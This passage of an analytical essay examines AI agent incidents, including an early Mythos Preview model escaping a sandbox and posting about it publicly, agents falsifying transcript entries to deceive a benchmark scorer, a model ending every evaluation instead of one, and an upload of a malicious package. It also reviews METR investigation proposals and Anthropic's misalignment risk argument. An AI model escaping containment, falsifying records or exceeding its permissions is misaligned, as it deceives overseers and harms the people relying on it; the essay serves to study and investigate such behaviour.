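| Question | Mythos Preview's posts | Falsified transcript entries | The government form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use beyond the score? | Yes, for anyone trying a similar escape | Yes, the technique could mislead anyone who relies on transcripts | Almost none |
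| Effect outlasts the task? | Yes, while the posts or copies of them exist | Yes, in the records and in the methods agents shared | Yes, until the agency discards the filing |
| Hidden from whom? | Nobody, as far as is known, though the sites were obscure | The scorer, according to the agents' reasoning | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Stops when told, or given an allowed route? | It had an allowed way to report its success, and still posted | Not tested, since nobody intervened and many tasks were impossible | Not tested, though it turned to the real form after losing the practice copy |
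| Can anyone undo it? | Only partly, because readers may have made copies | Largely, once someone finds the false entries | Probably, by telling the agency |
| Recurs in unrelated tasks? | Another early version published code without permission | Many agents tried it, but on one benchmark | Other Claude models submitted real forms, mostly in similar tests |

A step's usefulness, duration and reversibility determine how dangerous it is, whatever the agent wanted. The other questions are better guides to the agent's aims, so it would be a mistake to just count the worrying answers in each column. A developer can use the answers about danger to decide what to contain immediately, and investigate the agent's aims afterwards.

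The form is the easiest of the three cases to judge. Filing it made no later act easier, so it wasn't preparation. If the model had known the page was real, filing the form would have been overreach, but it still wouldn't have been preparation.

The falsified entries were preparation. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents had working tools for falsifying new entries by 13 July but had not found a way to alter old ones, as the "poisoned" agents needed to do. The tests may therefore have been small more because the technique was unfinished than because the agents were holding back. The agents' reasoning suggests that they were preparing to cheat on a benchmark. The same technique could hide sabotage from a company's staff, but an agent would also need a reason to commit sabotage, and the investigators found no plan for it.

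### Why Mythos Preview published its escape

The posts are harder to interpret. Anthropic is fairly confident that the posts and similar incidents were, "at least loosely", attempts to do the user's task by unwanted means rather than to pursue an unrelated hidden goal. It doesn't believe that any version of the model it tested would work coherently towards another unwanted outcome.

The word "loosely" is needed because the user had asked for a message and the model sent one. Under Ward and colleagues' test, telling the researcher about the escape was not a sufficient reason to publish it, since the email could do that. The model may have treated an email as poor proof. It may also have imitated human security researchers, who often publish what they find, without accounting for the fact that this test was private.

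Anthropic could try to separate these explanations by rerunning the test and having the researcher reply at once that the message had arrived and the task was complete. A model that wanted to be believed should have no reason to post anything after that reply. If it posted anyway, both imitation and an interest in reaching other readers would be more plausible. Anthropic could check for that interest by giving the model something worth publishing during an unrelated task in which it had nothing to prove.

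The system card describes one apparent recurrence. While preparing some code for an Anthropic employee, an early version of Mythos Preview posted it on a public page, against the employee's wishes. A goal of spreading information would explain both publications, but so would a habit of using public websites as convenient places to put things, without considering who else might read them. The habit is the simpler explanation, because in each case the model had something to show or deliver.

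Anthropic calls the code leak reckless, by which it means only that the model seemed to ignore an explicit or common-sense safety constraint. It doesn't generally use the word to imply anything about the model's reasoning, so the label doesn't establish that the model noticed a risk and carried on, which the Model Penal Code's definition requires.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 has a section on a related behaviour, the model's propensity to publish harmful content to public package registries, as the contents list in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* shows. Mythos 5 did this when it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. It was trying to reach a target, whereas Mythos Preview had already finished its task, so a similar act in two models doesn't imply that they had the same aim.

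### What METR wants an investigation to establish

According to The Decoder, METR proposes that investigations of serious incidents establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with what safeguards, and how the models' reasoning changed during the incident. Investigators would also try to find out whether agents tried to deceive people or colluded, and whether they would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances.

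That last question is the most useful for recognising preparation, but investigators can't answer it from a record of the incident. An agent that stopped after a small trial may have reached a limit it respected, or it may have run out of time. Investigators have to rerun the agent with more time, more access or a technique that works, and see how far it goes.

To investigate the falsified entries, researchers could give similar agents a reliable way to alter a transcript in a sealed environment. The transcript's reader would be an automatic scorer in some runs and a person deciding whether to shut the agent down in others. Agents that altered the transcript only for the scorer would be cheating to pass, but it would be much more worrying if they also altered it for the person, particularly if they were already sure to pass.

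A test like this is staged, so it can provoke behaviour as well as reveal it. Anthropic reports that an early version of Mythos Preview refused to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) or the company's most sensitive security keys, even under pressure. But when outside evaluators began a transcript with turns in which the model was already sabotaging its safeguards, Mythos Preview was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage.

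The model might have been willing to finish something it wouldn't start, or it might have been continuing the role the evaluators had written for it. The result matters either way, because agents sometimes inherit unfinished work. An agent that finds another agent's tools and notes is in a somewhat similar position, though it would be reading about the other agent's acts rather than acts that appeared to be its own.

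METR also wants investigators to look for root causes in training. They should ask whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. This would require searching the training data for similar incidents and interviewing staff. For a more thorough investigation, they could remove part of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears. If agents stopped falsifying records after the developer removed tasks that had rewarded them for getting round obstacles, that would be good evidence that training caused the falsification, but not good evidence against a lasting goal, which training could also have produced.

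METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones to establish basic facts sooner. The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was narrow in this sense. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* welcomed it but complained that the team was far too small and could answer only seven set questions. The complaint is fair about what remains unknown, but it isn't a reason to doubt what the investigators found about the days they covered.

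### Arguing from a model's aims to its safety

Developers also make claims about intent when they assess the risk of a whole model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on misalignment in high-stakes settings that covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that this section gives the most formal of the report's three accounts of how catastrophe might happen. The other two concern automated AI research and chemical or biological weapons.

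Anthropic distinguishes misalignment it knows about from misalignment it may have missed, and pervasive misalignment from misalignment that depends on context. It argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.

Anthropic considers severe, pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed, but claims only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it has. Its argument about pervasive misalignment therefore depends heavily on the evidence that no such misalignment exists. That evidence comes from Anthropic's experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to be adversarial, a review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests.

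The risk of catastrophe depends heavily on how likely a model is to have a hidden harmful goal. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 2% chance that a model has a hidden, pervasive goal that would lead to catastrophe unless safeguards stopped it, and that the safeguards have a 60% chance of stopping it. The risk is then 0.8% (0.02 × 0.40). If the chance of such a goal were 10%, the same safeguards would leave a risk of 4%. Anthropic lists several ways its evidence could fail. For example, models may recognise tests more often than it believes, or may be better at acting covertly. ITmedia reports that Anthropic raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August.

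METR reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions in response to its comments.

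In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi says in a heading that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. These judgments are compatible, since a poor argument can have a true conclusion. But the reviewers' agreement about the risk doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's evidence, because reviewers working from a company's report can test whether the conclusions follow from it but can't check the transcripts behind it. Jurkovic and colleagues expect the terms of future reviews to be different, after Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators.

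### If serious harm needs no intent to harm

An agent can cause a disaster without wanting one, so the effort to identify its aims is arguably misplaced. A wish to pass was enough to produce the Hugging Face attack. In a smaller incident, an Anthropic researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to end one evaluation. Despite specific warnings to be careful, it ended every similar evaluation that anyone was running, though it had no evident interest in the others.

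Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview supports the objection. Anthropic compares the model to a skilled mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but can put clients in greater danger by taking them on harder climbs. Mythos Preview seemed safer than Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's tests of inclinations alone. Anthropic attributes the greater danger to what the model can do and to people trusting it with more. If ability grows fast enough, a capable agent's ordinary carelessness could do more damage than a weak agent with bad aims.

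The objection is right about emergencies. A company whose servers are under attack should shut the attacker out without waiting to learn the attacker's intent. The objection is also right that developers can't treat an agent as safe merely because it means no harm.

After the emergency, though, the right remedy depends on the cause. Anthropic blamed its incidents on both its own security and its models. Sealing the test environment fixes the security failure but leaves the model just as willing to do harm at the next opportunity. Training a model to weigh evidence fairly won't help much if it knows its victims are real and doesn't care. Giving it a way to abandon an impossible task may help if it is stuck, but not if it wants access for another purpose.

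Getting the cause wrong can therefore leave a danger in place. thezvi relays a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin about a letter from Anthropic to the US Congress. Anthropic wrote that its incidents were best understood as a consequence of misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", a claim it later backed away from. The letter mentioned only two explanations, a faulty test and a model with bad goals, and left out recklessness. Someone who accepted that these were the only options might have concluded that correcting the configuration would fix the problem.

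The reason agents cheat also affects how a developer can predict future incidents. If agents cheat only because they are stuck, the developer can learn a lot about them from how often tasks fail. If an agent has a goal beyond its task, the developer needs to know what the agent can access and whether anyone would notice.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that agents commit 50 serious breaches in a month, 48 because they are stuck and two because they want lasting access. The developer gives them a way to quit, which prevents 40 of the 48. Breaches fall from 50 to 10, but the two by agents seeking access remain. Their share has risen from 4% to 20%, so each remaining breach deserves a closer look than before.
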